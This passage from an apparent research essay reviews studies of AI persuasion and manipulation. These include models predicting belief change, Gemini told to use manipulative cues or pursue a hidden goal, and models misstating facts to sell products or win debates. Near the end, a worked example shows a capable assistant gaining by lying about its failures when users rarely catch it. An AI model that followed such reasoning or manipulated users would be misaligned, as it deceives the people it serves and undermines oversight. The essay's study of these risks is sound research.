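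Four models then read each conversation and the person's first rating, and predicted the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, but a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Its predictions were off by 14.3 points on average. People's ratings moved by about 16 points on average, so predicting no change for everyone would have been off by about 16. The other three models had average errors of about that size. Demographic details and personality scores made little difference to most of the predictions.

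GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate, with a correlation of 0.54, when the adviser had a harmful aim and knew the user's profile. Shen and colleagues suggest that blatant strategies have more predictable effects. The task was easier than planning, because the models saw the whole conversation, including the user's replies, whereas a planner has to predict a message's effect before sending it.

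Poor predictions can still help a system that chooses among many messages. Suppose it writes 12 replies, their real effects follow a bell curve, and its predictions correlate with those effects at 0.46. The reply with the highest predicted effect would then beat a random one by about 0.75 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.63 for a perfect predictor. But Shen and colleagues measured prediction across different people and topics, and it may be harder to predict which of several replies would affect one person most.

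### Do manipulative tactics work?

Shen and colleagues also tested existing methods for detecting manipulation in text. Of nine measures, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how much people's beliefs changed, and that correlation was weak (0.14). How manipulative a message looks may therefore be a poor guide to whether it changes someone's mind.

The Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people support the same conclusion. In the public policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues had another model look for eight manipulative cues in Gemini 3 Pro's replies. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a hidden goal. Both versions changed people's views more than information cards with a similar slant, but the version told to manipulate was not significantly more effective than the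 other.

Instructions to manipulate strengthened more people's existing beliefs in the finance experiments and led more people to switch sides in the health experiments. They did not make people significantly more willing to commit money in any of the three areas. The model was most influential on finance and least on health, and results in India differed from those in the United States and the United Kingdom. A system that understands one group of people accurately may therefore be wrong about another.

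People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the cues Gemini used most. If they did put people off, Gemini was making the same mistake as the assistant that lies to careful users. But these are correlations, and Gemini may have turned to fear and guilt when a person was already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made.

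These experiments don't show what a system would do if training rewarded it for influence. Gemini's instructions specified which cues to use, whereas reward would reinforce the use of cues that worked and discourage the use of those that backfired, and the model wouldn't need to understand why.

### Does capability make manipulation or honesty easier?

A more capable assistant has less to hide, because it fails less often. Zaman and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters. In three of their six tasks, models could misstate facts to win a debate, sell a product or promote a candidate. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and task, manipulation depended more on how much the model needed it to succeed than on the instructions or the incentive. The other three tasks concerned what the models did or declared rather than claims about the world, and there this was true in none of the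 18 combinations. With only six tasks, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.106). If it holds, models that can succeed honestly should misstate facts less. However, capability helps only where the model can use it to change the facts, as when an assistant repairs a faulty spreadsheet. It would not remove the reason to mislead when a model has to sell a defective product.

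Capability can also make lies harder to catch. Suppose a weak assistant fails at 400 of 1,000 tasks, and users catch 80% of its lies. It does best by admitting every failure. A stronger assistant fails at only 50 tasks, but its lies are more plausible and users catch only half of them, so it does best by lying about all 50.

Averaged over all tasks, that gain is only 0.0075, so training would put little pressure on the stronger assistant to start lying. But an assistant that can estimate $c$ can find the lie by planning, before training has reinforced it. Greater capability could therefore make an assistant less likely to learn manipulation through training but more likely to plan it.

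Which effect is larger also depends on the observers. If their checking tools improve along with the assistant, $c$ can stay above two-thirds, and honesty remains the best policy. People also tend to give more capable systems harder tasks, which can keep the failure rate from falling and make the results harder to check. Some models don't seem to use what they could know about an observer. For example, the customer-service models lied to trusting and distrustful customers equally often.
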